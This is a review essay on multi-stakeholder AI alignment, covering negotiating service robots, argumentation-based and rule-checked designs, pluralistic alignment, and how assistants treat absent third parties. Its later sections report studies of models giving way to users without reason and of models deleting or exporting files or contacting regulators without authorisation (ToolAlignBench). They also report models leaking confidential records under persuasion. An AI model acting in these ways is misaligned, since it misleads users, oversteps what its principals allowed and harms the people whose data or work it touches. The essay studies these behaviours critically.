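Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, of the Aithos Research Foundation in Amsterdam, draw a much broader conclusion than Arrow or Sen did. They write that fair alignment with multiple stakeholders in a single system is "impossible as such", citing a 2026 manuscript by Henselmans, Libert, Pier van Gosliga and Zwart, *Unified AI alignment is impossible*. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans state the result without its proof or a list of its assumptions, so readers cannot check it from their paper.

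Libert and colleagues say that "Sen-style paradoxes" cannot prevent fair aggregation when every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it. The second requirement makes sense given Sen's example, in which both men preferred that Prude read the book, but Prude had authority over his own reading and didn't permit it. So the impossibility probably concerns cases in which people disagree or their authority conflicts with what they all want. If so, it doesn't show how often such cases occur, and a robot could still treat a household fairly when they don't.

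The Aithos Foundation also says on its website that its research shows a single, universally applied value system to be "both impossible and undesirable". This is a different claim, because a robot could follow one household's agreement without applying the same values to every other household.

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) defend a comparable thesis in *Mission Impossible* and state its assumptions more explicitly. When groups hold coherent but conflicting moral judgements about the same action in the same context, no single non-degenerate policy can satisfy them all. This is unsurprising, since a camera cannot be both on and off. More interestingly, they argue that combining judgements can produce a policy that is misaligned with every group. For example, if the daughter wants clear video and the care worker wants none, a robot might compromise on a blurred picture. The daughter couldn't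 see whether her father was breathing, and the care worker would still be on camera, so both might consider the compromise the worst option.

Both claims concern a single system, but people who cannot agree don't always have to share one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is often no great loss if each party runs its own AI system, subject to minimal safety standards. The blogger aashishreddy reports in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* that Mishra's argument from Sen's theorem also supports systems tailored to individual users, with some protection for third parties.

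People who want different writing assistants can use separate systems. This doesn't help the care worker, because having her own robot wouldn't stop the daughter's robot from filming her. The assumption of a single system therefore holds best for bystanders, since a machine affects them whether or not they have any control over it.

The claims also depend on what "fair" means, since people who disagree about outcomes may still agree on a procedure. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes recent work that would count such agreement as a form of alignment. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of agreement. For example, the daughter and the care worker could both accept the Borda count while knowing that it violates independence.

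The paper predicts that even with such an agreement, fair procedures alone cannot fully solve the alignment problem, because other sources of misalignment remain. For example, a household might agree on how to vote and still have a robot that mistakes kneeling for falling.

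## Prototype robots that weigh several people's values

A household that agrees on a procedure still needs a machine that can carry it out. Software engineers have begun to build such machines, mostly as research prototypes for airports, shops and hospitals. Their published rules are exact enough to test by hand.

### Ethical preferences as requirements

Software engineers normally collect requirements, which are statements of what a system must do, before they write the program. Autili and colleagues propose treating people's ethical preferences as runtime requirements, which the system gathers and revises while it operates. Designers would still fix in advance the legal limits and the procedure for handling preferences, but they would leave "empty slots" in the software for the preferences.

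Their monitoring drone, for example, has to obey aviation rules, but it can choose its route, its sensors and how often it collects data. It might record in fine detail over an empty reserve and more coarsely near houses, and it might stay further from nests in the breeding season.

A designer could write all of that as one fixed rule with location and season as inputs. But under the proposal, the drone should also adapt when residents change their minds. If people in a village start to object after it flies over a funeral, it should record less there without waiting for a software update.

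Self-adaptive systems can already adjust to a falling battery charge, because a sensor can measure it and a designer can set a minimum, but no sensor measures how much villagers mind a drone. Autili and colleagues add that even a clearly stated requirement, such as respecting residents' privacy, has no single correct interpretation. They ask how a system could learn from feedback without letting people manipulate the system, and how residents who never operate the drone could take part without making it adapt too slowly.

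They offer no concrete solution to these problems. But several of the same researchers have built prototypes that address a much narrower problem, deciding who goes first when two people want the same thing.

### From a questionnaire to a profile

The prototypes rely on an ethical profile, a machine-readable record of how one person ranks ethical considerations in a given context. The profile consists of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as giving way to someone who is ill. Dispositions vary in strength with the circumstances, so a profile can give the same disposition more weight in a hospital than in an airport.

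Donati and colleagues start from a questionnaire with 13 scenarios. In one, a post office's queue machine breaks down just as the respondent is leaving, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. The respondent says whether she would stop to help. She then rates from 1 to 5 how much four things affected her choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for herself, her personal experience and respect for the law. If she would help and rates the consequences for others at 4, the software can record a disposition. If she would help but rates them at 1, Donati and colleagues treat her answer as inconsistent and record nothing.

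This filter can discard sensible answers. For example, someone who used to work in a post office might help because of her experience but rate the consequences for the clerk low, and the filter could discard her answer. The filter also has to identify "yes" as the kind answer at the post office and "no" as the law-abiding answer in the scenario about stealing fruit from a private park. Donati and colleagues have not yet written a program that can do this. They call the filter an oracle and assume for now that it exists.

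They also intend each disposition to apply to every scenario that raises the same considerations. A person's willingness to take the fruit would therefore count as evidence about that person's other choices where the main issue is the law. But many people who would pick a pear in an empty park would never drive without insurance.

*Ethics-based Automated Negotiation in the Decision-making of Autonomous Systems* (Memon, 2025) describes software that generates such questionnaires automatically. The robots use a finished profile as given, so any mistakes in it carry over into their decisions.

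### Two robots and one lift

*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that take passengers in wheelchairs through an airport. One passenger, Alice, is an athlete with an injured leg, and another, Bob, is elderly and late for his flight. Each has used an app to give their robot a profile and a list of conditions that currently apply to them. The lift holds only one wheelchair and its robot, so the robots have to work out who goes first.

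The robots do this by exchanging offers. Each offer states the task, here taking the lift, and some of the sender's conditions. The receiving robot adds up the grades its user gave those conditions, then subtracts the total for its user's own conditions. It accepts the offer if the result is above zero.

Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly. Alice grades being elderly at 2, but her own injury and anxiety about flying total 4, so her robot rejects the offer and discloses her injury. Bob's robot rejects that because his gate has changed and his flight is about to board. It then discloses the emergency, which Alice grades at 5. This raises Bob's total to 7, above Alice's 4, so her robot lets him go first.

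Each robot uses only its own user's grades, so this method avoids a problem with adding up everyone's scores, which requires deciding whether Alice's 5 means the same as Bob's 5. Alice also loses by her own standards, which may make the result easier for her to accept.

The same two people meet again in a hospital, where their robots need to pass through a narrow corridor in opposite directions. Bob's profile for hospitals puts an injured person's medical needs above his own treatment, so this time the same procedure lets Alice go first.

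To protect their users' privacy, the robots disclose one condition at a time, starting with the one their own user grades highest. This can still reveal more than necessary. If Bob's robot had started with the emergency, it would have won at once by 5 to 4, without revealing to Alice's robot that he was elderly. But Bob's robot has no access to Alice's grades, so it could not have predicted this.

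When Memon and colleagues tested the system on real robots, the robots reached an agreement in over 73% of scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average. When they cannot agree, they use a built-in rule, such as first come, first served. The researchers call this resorting to hard ethics, although few laws specify who may enter a lift first. The agreement rate also depends on the profiles in the test, and would be lower for people who gave high grades only to their own conditions.

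### One robot and two people

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for a single robot that represents both people. In the paper's example, a robot in a shopping centre is guiding Alice and her small child to a toilet when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to the pharmacy. Alice's and Bob's profiles rank six dispositions from 1 to 5.

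| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

Bob is interrupting, so the robot makes the first offer on his behalf and discloses that he is elderly. It then evaluates the offer using Alice's ranks. She ranks elderly people at 2, and her own conditions total 7 (4 for the child and 3 for urgency), so the robot rejects the offer on her behalf.

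The robot then discloses, on Alice's behalf, that she has a small child. Bob ranks people with a small child at 5, above elderly people at 4, and being elderly is his only condition. The robot therefore accepts on his behalf and carries on to the toilet. The whole exchange takes place inside the robot, so neither person has to speak.

To test the program, Reichert and colleagues invented 10 users. For each of the 45 possible pairs, they worked out by hand who should win, once with each person as the interrupter. The program, which controlled a simulated robot, gave the expected result in all 90 cases. In separate speed tests it took about 1 to 2 seconds, even when each profile contained 100 dispositions. About one second of that went to starting the part of the software that handles the second user.

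These results are good evidence that the program follows its rule correctly and quickly. But the researchers worked out the expected results from the same profiles and conditions that they gave the program, so the tests don't show whether people would accept its decisions.

Testing whether people accept the robot's decisions would require real visitors. Before the robot decides, researchers could ask the visitors who should go first. Afterwards, they could ask the person who was not chosen whether the decision was reasonable, and compare the answers with those of people who had simply queued. Reichert and colleagues suggest studies with real users as a next step, and expect that these could reveal mismatches between people's stated preferences and their experience of the robot's decisions.

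### Who interrupts and what the robot discloses first

When both people are considerate, the rule can have the strange result that the robot serves whoever interrupts. Suppose Alice's only condition is her child and Bob's is his age, and each ranks the other's condition at 5 and their own at 1. If Bob interrupts, the robot uses Alice's ranks, which put his age at 5 and her child at 1, so it serves Bob. If Alice interrupts, it uses Bob's ranks, which put her child at 5 and his age at 1, so it serves Alice.

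Under this rule, the result can depend on which user interrupts. Reichert and colleagues report that this made no difference in their tests, which may be true of their 10 invented users. They also describe an agreement as the outcome that both users would consider the most ethical, but the robot checks only whether the person who receives an offer would give way, not whether the person who makes it would too. So when two considerate people meet, one of them goes first even though that person's own ranks imply that the other should have.

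Two selfish people cause the opposite problem. If each ranks their own condition at 5 and the other's at 1, they cannot agree, and under first come, first served the robot stays with the person it is already helping, so the order matters again. The order usually doesn't matter when only one person would give way, which may have been true of most of the 45 pairs. The researchers may also have counted "no agreement" as the same outcome in both orders, even though the robot would have served different people.

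The order in which the robot discloses conditions can also affect the outcome. Under the published rule, the negotiation ends when a person rejects an offer and has no more conditions to disclose. Suppose the robot is already helping Bob when Alice interrupts, and it discloses her urgency before her child. Bob ranks urgency at 3 and his own age at 4, so the robot rejects the offer, and because Bob has nothing more to disclose, the robot stays with him. If it had disclosed the child first, Alice would have won. The two-robot version avoids this by letting a robot that has run out of conditions send an empty offer and keep listening.

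Reichert and colleagues suggest that designers could handle more than two people by having them negotiate in pairs and combining the results. But the results may form a cycle. Suppose Bob keeps the ranks in the table. A mother ranks urgency at 5, small children at 4 and elderly people at 2, while a man in a hurry ranks elderly people at 5, urgency at 4 and small children at 3. If each person has one condition, Bob gives way to the mother, the mother gives way to the man in a hurry, and he gives way to Bob. The researchers leave to future work a policy for combining the results, which would have to break such cycles.

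### Adding up conditions

Adding ranks favours people with more conditions. Suppose the robot is helping Alice on a day when her only condition is a health problem, which she ranks at 5. A disabled, elderly visitor with crowd anxiety interrupts. By Alice's ranks, the visitor's conditions add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the robot leaves Alice to help the visitor, although Alice ranks each of those conditions below a health problem.

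This may be reasonable, since three difficulties can be harder to live with than one. But the conditions on the list overlap. An old man with bad hips might count as elderly, disabled and having a health condition, which would give him a score of 9 by Alice's ranks, largely for a single problem. Designers could also change the result by splitting "urgency" into being late and needing a toilet, because someone in both situations would then score twice.

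Adding the ranks also treats them as amounts, when a person may have meant them only as an order. If Alice's highest rank were 10 instead of 5, her order would stay the same, but her health problem would outweigh the visitor's conditions by 10 to 7. Autili and colleagues want negotiation to handle different values without combining them into a single score. Both prototypes do combine them, which makes the calculation fast but leaves that part of the proposal untested.

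### People without a profile

The robot in the shopping centre serves registered customers. If it blocks the way of an unregistered visitor on crutches as it turns round to help Bob, the calculation doesn't include the visitor. Even Alice's child, who may be the one who needs the toilet, counts only as one of Alice's conditions.

The care worker in the older man's flat would also be missing from the calculation unless somebody registered her. Registering her would not help much, because the six dispositions concern whom to serve first, and she objects to how the robot treats her while it serves someone else. A designer could add a disposition to avoid filming people who object. But if the robot consulted only the resident's profile, her protection would depend on how highly he ranked that disposition. Autili and colleagues recognise that a system should take account of people it affects indirectly,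 but these prototypes don't show how to do it.

### Settling a dispute by argument

Another approach represents people by their reasons instead of their ranks. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose a software component named after the cricket who is Pinocchio's conscience. It contains an "avatar" for each stakeholder, a set of norms the stakeholder has supplied in advance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which also describes the design, explains that stakeholders cannot simply send the machine messages because it may have to decide in real time.

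*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), an earlier version of the work, illustrates how the method handles a conflict with a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where the drug is illegal. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The family's norms require it to tell the parents and, once they know, not to tell the police. The law's norms require it to tell the police. The manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. The teenager argues that the law doesn't apply if the drug is for medical use.

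The software turns these norms into arguments and works out which ones attack each other. It then looks for consistent sets of arguments that can defend themselves against every attack. If the drug were medicine, the teenager's argument would defeat the argument for calling the police and settle the dispute. But the house detects that the use is recreational, which defeats the teenager's argument. Two defensible positions remain: the law's argument for calling the police, and the family's and manufacturer's arguments against it.

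To choose whether to call the police, the software needs a ranking of values, which the researchers assume someone has supplied. Their ranking puts legality first and responsibility second. They consider two ways of comparing sets of values. The first favours calling the police, and the second produces a tie. If responsibility ranked above legality, the first method would favour not calling. Argument can therefore settle whether the drug is medicine, but the outcome of the remaining conflict of values depends on a ranking that somebody chose beforehand.

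The method doesn't favor people with more arguments, whereas the sum of ranks favors people with more conditions. The family and the manufacturer were on the same side, but they did not outvote the law. The 2023 version does more before it ranks the stakeholders. It first checks whether the arguments already resolve the dilemma, then combines the stakeholders' norms in case their joint expertise resolves it. It applies context-specific rules about which stakeholder takes precedence only if both steps fail.

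It can also explain a decision by tracing which arguments defeated which. The parents could learn that the house called the police because the law required it, and that the medical exception failed because of what the house observed. This is more helpful than a total of 7 against 5 because it gives them something specific to challenge, such as the observation.

However, stakeholders have to foresee the situations in which they want their norms to apply, and the arguments may support two options equally well. Liao and colleagues think that people who merely share an environment with a device should have a say in some of its behaviour, so a visitor could in principle have an avatar, but somebody would still have to write it. In the smart home, the teenager's argument is part of the family's norms, and a guest has no norms in the system. Autili and colleagues object that the rules are fixed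 in advance while people's values change.

### Rules that software can check

Engineers can also write explicit rules and use software to check them for conflicts before anyone builds the robot. Townsend and colleagues introduced social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules for this purpose in 2022. Each rule has a default response and may have exceptions. For example, a rule for the flat might be "when the robot detects a fall, then it sends the daughter a clip within one minute, unless a care worker is present". *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that these rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions, but not its overall objectives.

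In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues translated such rules into classical logic so that programs can reason about them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) applies the approach to an assistive robot called ALMI. Stakeholders started from principles such as human autonomy, chose practical proxies for them, such as whether a person had agreed, and wrote rules about those proxies. A program then checked for pairs of rules that no version of the robot could always obey together, and for redundant rules. The paper concludes that a compliant agent is infeasible if designers cannot find a workable combination of rules and capabilities. This outcome never arises with the negotiating robots, because they always have a fallback.

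*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict much like the one in the flat. A patient wears sensors that monitor her health. She asks for privacy and for the monitoring to stop, and has not agreed that the system may alert anyone, but it rates her risk as high. One rule requires it to notify her caregiver and another forbids this. A checker can find the conflict and the rules that cause it, but it cannot decide whether privacy or safety matters more. When the system cannot resolve the conflict itself, Silva Junior and colleagues leave the decision to the stakeholders and want it recorded along with the reasons.

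Their checker also found a problem with changing preferences while a system runs. Suppose the patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking her outdoors. Her new consent forbids the tracking, but another rule requires the system to finish the task it has started. The program gets stuck because it has no permitted way to follow her wishes, even though they are clear and nobody disputes them. A designer who wants to allow such changes therefore has to specify what happens to tasks already under way.

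### The costs of adapting to people

A robot that adapts to people's profiles is harder to predict than a queue, because Bob can count the people ahead of him but cannot know what a stranger's profile contains. Predictability matters less for a lift than for a hospital corridor, where the staff in Landuyt's study preferred a robot whose movements they could anticipate.

A robot that weighs several people's values is also harder to certify. Six dispositions, each with five possible ranks, allow 15,625 different profiles, so two users can have about 244 million combinations of profiles. If each person can also have any combination of six conditions, the number of cases rises to about a trillion. Reichert and colleagues checked 90 cases. An inspector could not review every decision, but could still certify properties of the procedure. For example, Memon and colleagues show that their negotiation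 always ends, whatever the profiles contain.

Designers could sensibly put serious matters in rules that software can check, and let robots negotiate only over the rest. Both negotiating prototypes already allow emergencies to override the result. The rule that a robot must not film a care worker who objects, except after a fall, belongs among the checked rules, because she may have no profile and shouldn't need one to avoid being filmed. Together, the rules and the negotiation would still be a fixed procedure with values built in, but people could at least inspect it.

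Adapting to people also requires sensitive information, such as their age, health and disabilities, and what they think of other people's. Serving people in the order they arrive requires none of this. Users of the shopping-centre robot can withhold a condition, but the robot then can't take it into account, and they may lose their turn. The robot deletes people's data once it no longer needs them. This protects their privacy but conflicts with Autili and colleagues' aim that systems keep records of the preferences and circumstances behind each decision so that others can audit it. If the robot wrongly abandoned Alice and deleted the data, she would struggle to prove it.

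People also have a reason to make false claims. Every rank is at least 1, so claiming another condition can only raise a person's total. Reichert and colleagues propose verifying some claims, for instance by scanning a boarding pass to confirm that a passenger is late, and inferring others from sensors. This would not work well for crowd anxiety. They assume that users cooperate and leave strategic behaviour to future work.

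Checking people's conditions, for example by looking at a boarding pass, would not reveal whether their ranks are sincere. Reichert and colleagues argue that the ranks don't privilege the user, because they apply equally to everyone. But an elderly man could favor himself by ranking elderly people at 5 and everything else at 1, even though those ranks apply equally to all elderly people. A younger, disabled mother who is in a hurry and has a health condition and crowd anxiety would score 5 by his ranks. He would never give way to her, because her score would have to be higher than his own 5.

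## How language-model assistants treat users and third parties

A language-model assistant can affect people other than its user. Suppose a daughter uses one to manage her father's care. It reads her email, drafts her messages to his care worker, answers questions in the family's group chat and books visits through her account with the care agency. The care worker has never used the assistant, but it affects what the agency reads about her and which hours she works.

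### How other people come into it

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed around one user and identifies five ways in which other people become involved. Several people may share an assistant or an account. An assistant may write to people or negotiate with them for its user. Separate users may depend on the same stored data. In one case, an app kept data from two people's separate sessions in a shared cache that did not distinguish between the two users. The user's emails, photos and calendar also contain information about other people. Finally, microphones and cameras pick up whoever is nearby.

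The review classifies 81% of the people involved as direct participants, but these include people who only receive what an assistant has written. Counting recipients as bystanders raises their share from 19% to about half. These are shares of the cases that researchers chose to study, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind occurs in daily life.

Part of the difficulty is technical. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that chat software normally puts all human input into a single "user" role, and that training usually reduces people's preferences to one score. When the daughter and her father both write in the group chat, the software pastes their messages into that role with their names attached, and the model has to work out from the text who wants what. The care worker isn't in the chat, so it may contain nothing about what she wants.

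### Three forms of pluralism

Developers who want a model to serve people with different values have mostly asked how it should represent those values in its answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public considers acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective someone asks it to take. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

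Suppose the daughter asks whether she should tell the care worker about the robot's camera before the first visit. In an invented survey, 70% of people say yes, 20% say only if the care worker asks, and 10% say there is no need.

| Form | What the daughter reads | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three answers, with the reasons for each | A poor answer can look as respectable as a good one |
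| Steerable | If she has asked for advice that puts her family's safety first, whatever follows from that view | Somebody has to decide which views the model may adopt |
| Distributional | One answer, which is "yes" in 70% of such conversations, "only if she asks" in 20% and "no need" in 10% | Somebody has to choose the population, and its harmful opinions come along with the rest |

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The designer must decide whether, for example, 10% is significant. They suggest that a model could reduce false balance by stating how much support each answer has, though they note that current models struggle to do this.

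None of the three definitions requires the model to consider the person the answer is about. In a hypothetical group of 100 households like the daughter's, 20 users would rather keep quiet about the camera. If an assistant always recommends telling the care worker, and everyone follows its advice, 80 users get the advice they wanted and all 100 care workers know about the camera. A steerable assistant represents the users better, because all 100 get the advice they wanted, but 20 care workers don't find out about the camera.

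*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a simulation. An artificial assistant helped one character in a grid-like world that also contained a bystander. The researchers measured empowerment, which is roughly how much a character can still influence what happens. The assistant tried only to help its user, but it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending strongly on its objective and abilities. These assistants were not language models, so the figures don't predict how often a real one harms anybody, but they do show that such harm can happen without malice from the user or the assistant.

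### Aligned for whom, and at what cost

LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that we cannot call a system aligned in the abstract; we have to ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), who may not do what the principal wants.

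On his account, misalignment has three sources. The system may optimise a poor stand-in for the real goal. The people who rely on it may be unable to check what it does. And it may serve some people's goals at other people's expense. Fixing one of these does not fix the others. The daughter's assistant could write exactly the complaint she asked for and show her every step, and the care worker could still lose her job because a cancelled bus made her late for a visit.

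LaCroix groups users with developers and companies as "shareholders", and calls the people a system affects "stakeholders". He expects misalignment to be most serious when the two groups are different people. He also predicts that alignment becomes harder as a system becomes more general, spreads to more settings and affects a more varied public. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a narrow goal and few direct stakeholders, whereas a general assistant may write to anyone in its user's address book.

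He proposes that institutions govern the system through audits, incident reports and ways for affected people to contest decisions. This is sensible, but one of his arguments for it is too strong. He holds that misalignment is in principle impossible to measure when the goal is complex enough, because anyone who could reliably measure the gap could use that measure to write a better goal. That may be true of a complete measure. But a tester can count how often an assistant reveals a care worker's home address without a full theory of what a good assistant would do, and the count partly shows how much harm misalignment does.

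### Making disagreement visible

An assistant can also fail absent people by agreeing too readily with the user. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a model may look pluralistic across its users and still tell each of them that they are right. In a conversation, they want an assistant to state the limits of any view it expresses, name the conflict when other reasonable people would disagree, and change its position only for a reason. By that standard, if the daughter insists that her complaint is fair, the assistant could agree because of a new fact about the visit, but not because she is annoyed.

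To illustrate the problem, researchers wrote 198 two-turn conversations about health, money, politics and other subjects. In each, the user asks for guidance and makes a claim about a contested matter, then insists on the claim without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of the conversations. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of them, did so in 81.4%. Human coders judged that only 18.4% of Claude's revisions and 11.2% of GPT-4o's rested on a principled reason.

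These figures probably overstate the fault. The user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations, so moving towards it was not always a mistake. The user never offered a new argument, so a model could make a principled revision only by thinking of a new argument itself. The coders also had to label a revision "capitulation" whenever its basis was ambiguous.

The paper's summary score is less useful than these counts. For each reply under pressure, it multiplies three numbers:

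score = S × G × R

S is 1 if the reply marks the limits of its view, G is 1 if it names the conflict, and each is otherwise 0. R rates the reason for revising or standing firm from 0 to 1. The average score therefore cannot exceed the share of replies that mark their limits. Claude marked its limits in 11.6% of replies, but its reported average is 0.21, so one of the two figures appears to be wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative, and it is reasonable to treat it that way.

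Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, make a related complaint about how developers evaluate models. A model can have a high average score even if its answers regularly fail one group, and developers often discard examples on which raters disagree. The researchers wrote 91 prompts in which goals conflicted, stakeholders disagreed or important information was missing. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses from four models handled the difficulty well, and another 13.5% did so partly. The prompts were synthetic and deliberately hard, so the models would probably do better in ordinary conversations.

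Visible disagreement would help the care worker if the assistant pointed out that she might describe the late visit differently. The daughter might then ask her before complaining. But the assistant would have to raise the care worker's side unprompted, and the daughter might still send the complaint after reading it. Neither study measured harm to people outside the conversation.

### The case for a common default

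The best argument for giving every assistant the same default is that bystanders cannot choose the settings. If protection depends on each user's values, the care worker is protected only with considerate families, and she may not know whether she works for one. A common rule against, say, searching a user's mailbox for signs that somebody else is ill would protect her in every household, even if she did not know the assistant existed. A single rule would also be easier to audit, as it is for robots.

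This argument allows plenty of pluralism. Users could still choose an assistant's tone, its religious outlook or the political tradition it writes in, as long as the choice mostly affects themselves. Sorensen and colleagues expect customisation to stay within guardrails, and they accept that varied answers are undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

A mistake in a common default also affects every conversation where the default applies. A rule against discussing absent people would stop the daughter from spreading a rumour about the care worker, but it would also stop a nanny from asking for help with an employer who had taken her passport. Because the absent person may not be the weaker party, a good default should require the model to assess who could be hurt and how badly. That procedure is fixed, but it leaves much to the model's judgement.

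### What the companies publish

The companies that make assistants already write such defaults. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude on conflicts between third parties and users or operators (businesses that build products on Claude). Under this guidance, Claude should do what is most beneficial, "like a contractor who builds what their clients want" but who won't break the safety codes that protect others.

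The protection is weaker than the comparison with safety codes suggests. A builder may not trade a fire exit for a larger kitchen, but under the guidance, Claude is meant to weigh most potential harms against benefits, including educational, creative, economic and emotional value and indirect benefits to Anthropic. Claude is also meant never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

The guidance also generally sets a higher standard for what Claude does uninstructed than for what someone has told it to do, and it generally treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that happens through another person's free choice. Claude would therefore need a stronger justification to email the agency about the care worker on its own initiative than to draft a complaint that the daughter reads and sends, even though the two emails could do the care worker the same harm.

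Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should not weigh these against other considerations, and no operator or user can lift them. Users can change some defaults, for example by asking for blunter feedback or crude language. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests.

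OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranking rules and instructions by authority. Its 2025 versions let users change many style defaults but do not let users or developers override certain higher rules. One of these rules forbids the assistant to give out private or sensitive information about people, and what counts as private depends partly on context. The Model Spec also gives no authority to instructions inside emails, files or web pages. This makes it harder for a stranger to hijack the daughter's assistant. It also means that "please don't forward this" in the care worker's email does not bind the assistant, though it is still information about what the care worker wants.

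Both companies' firmest rules cover grave harms, and OpenAI's privacy rule gives the care worker more definite protection than a general instruction to weigh her interests would. Neither document specifies what the assistant should write for the complaint about the late visit, and a model might not follow the published rules in practice.

### An organisation against the public

*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested what models do when an organisation's instructions conflict with the welfare of people outside it. Each model's task was to summarise internal company documents and write a log, but it could also send emails and export, change or delete files. In half of the 128 scenarios, the documents revealed wrongdoing, such as the sale of expired medicine. The other half looked similar but contained no wrongdoing. Each of 12 models was tested on every scenario five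 times.

The researchers counted a run as misaligned if the model exported, changed or deleted files, or emailed an outsider such as a regulator or journalist. Emails to the company's own compliance staff did not count. The table gives percentages of all runs for six of the models.

| Model | Any misaligned action | Contacted outsiders | Reported internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
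| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.5 | 14.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.4 | 26.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen Coder 32B | 47.3 | 6.3 | 44.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 47.7 | 14.4 | 35.3 |

Across all the models, outsiders were contacted in 13.0% of runs when the documents revealed wrongdoing and 2.8% when they didn't, which is good evidence that the documents' content affected the models' behavior. But the first column is poor evidence that models put the public first, because it counts both warning a regulator and deleting the evidence as misbehavior. Qwen misbehaved in 47.3% of runs but contacted outsiders in only 6.3%, so in at least 41% it handled files in ways nobody had asked for, which may not have helped any patient.

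GPT-5-mini was the most obedient model. In nearly every run it wrote its log and did nothing else, even though half of the documents described serious wrongdoing. Keluskar and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI training its models to put system-level instructions above those of users and third parties. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

One experiment tested whether safety training causes models to contact outsiders, using versions of four models that other people had altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. When documents revealed wrongdoing, the rate of outside contact was lower in the altered versions of Mistral (0.3%, compared with 27.5% in the original) and Gemma (6.9%, compared with 43.4%), but slightly higher in the altered version of Llama (18.4%, compared with 17.5%). Safety training may therefore be a cause in some models, though the altered versions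 could differ from the originals in other ways.

Keluskar and colleagues want a model's behaviour to be predictable, so that an organisation knows what it is deploying, but they don't say which behaviour is right. Predictability also matters to the public, since a false alarm can ruin an innocent company's employees. But a model that predictably logs the sale of expired medicine and tells nobody leaves patients at risk. Anthropic accepts a risk of this kind. In its January 2026 constitution, it tells Claude to rule out unauthorised reports to outsiders for now, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough. Keluskar and colleagues tested mostly small models on invented documents, and they tested no Claude model, so their results don't show whether Claude follows this instruction.

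### Several users and absent people

Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models, including more recent and capable ones, in simulated offices. In the first test, employees of different rank gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to choose which to follow and carry them out. In the second, it had to guard confidential records, such as salaries, from people who tried to persuade it to give them access. In the third, it had to find a meeting time that suited everyone.

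The researchers scored the choice of instructions with a measure called F1. If A is the set of instructions that a model accepts and V the set it should accept, then

F1 = 2 × |A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|)

where the bars mean the number of instructions in a set. A model that should accept five instructions, and accepts four of them plus a wrong one, scores 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8, or 80%.

| Model | Choosing instructions (F1) | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised people | Arranging meetings |
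|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |

Models were less reliable when their instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when they were compatible and 86.8% when they clashed. Some models also protected secrets less well in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a company that tested it only with single questions would have overestimated how well it protected secrets.

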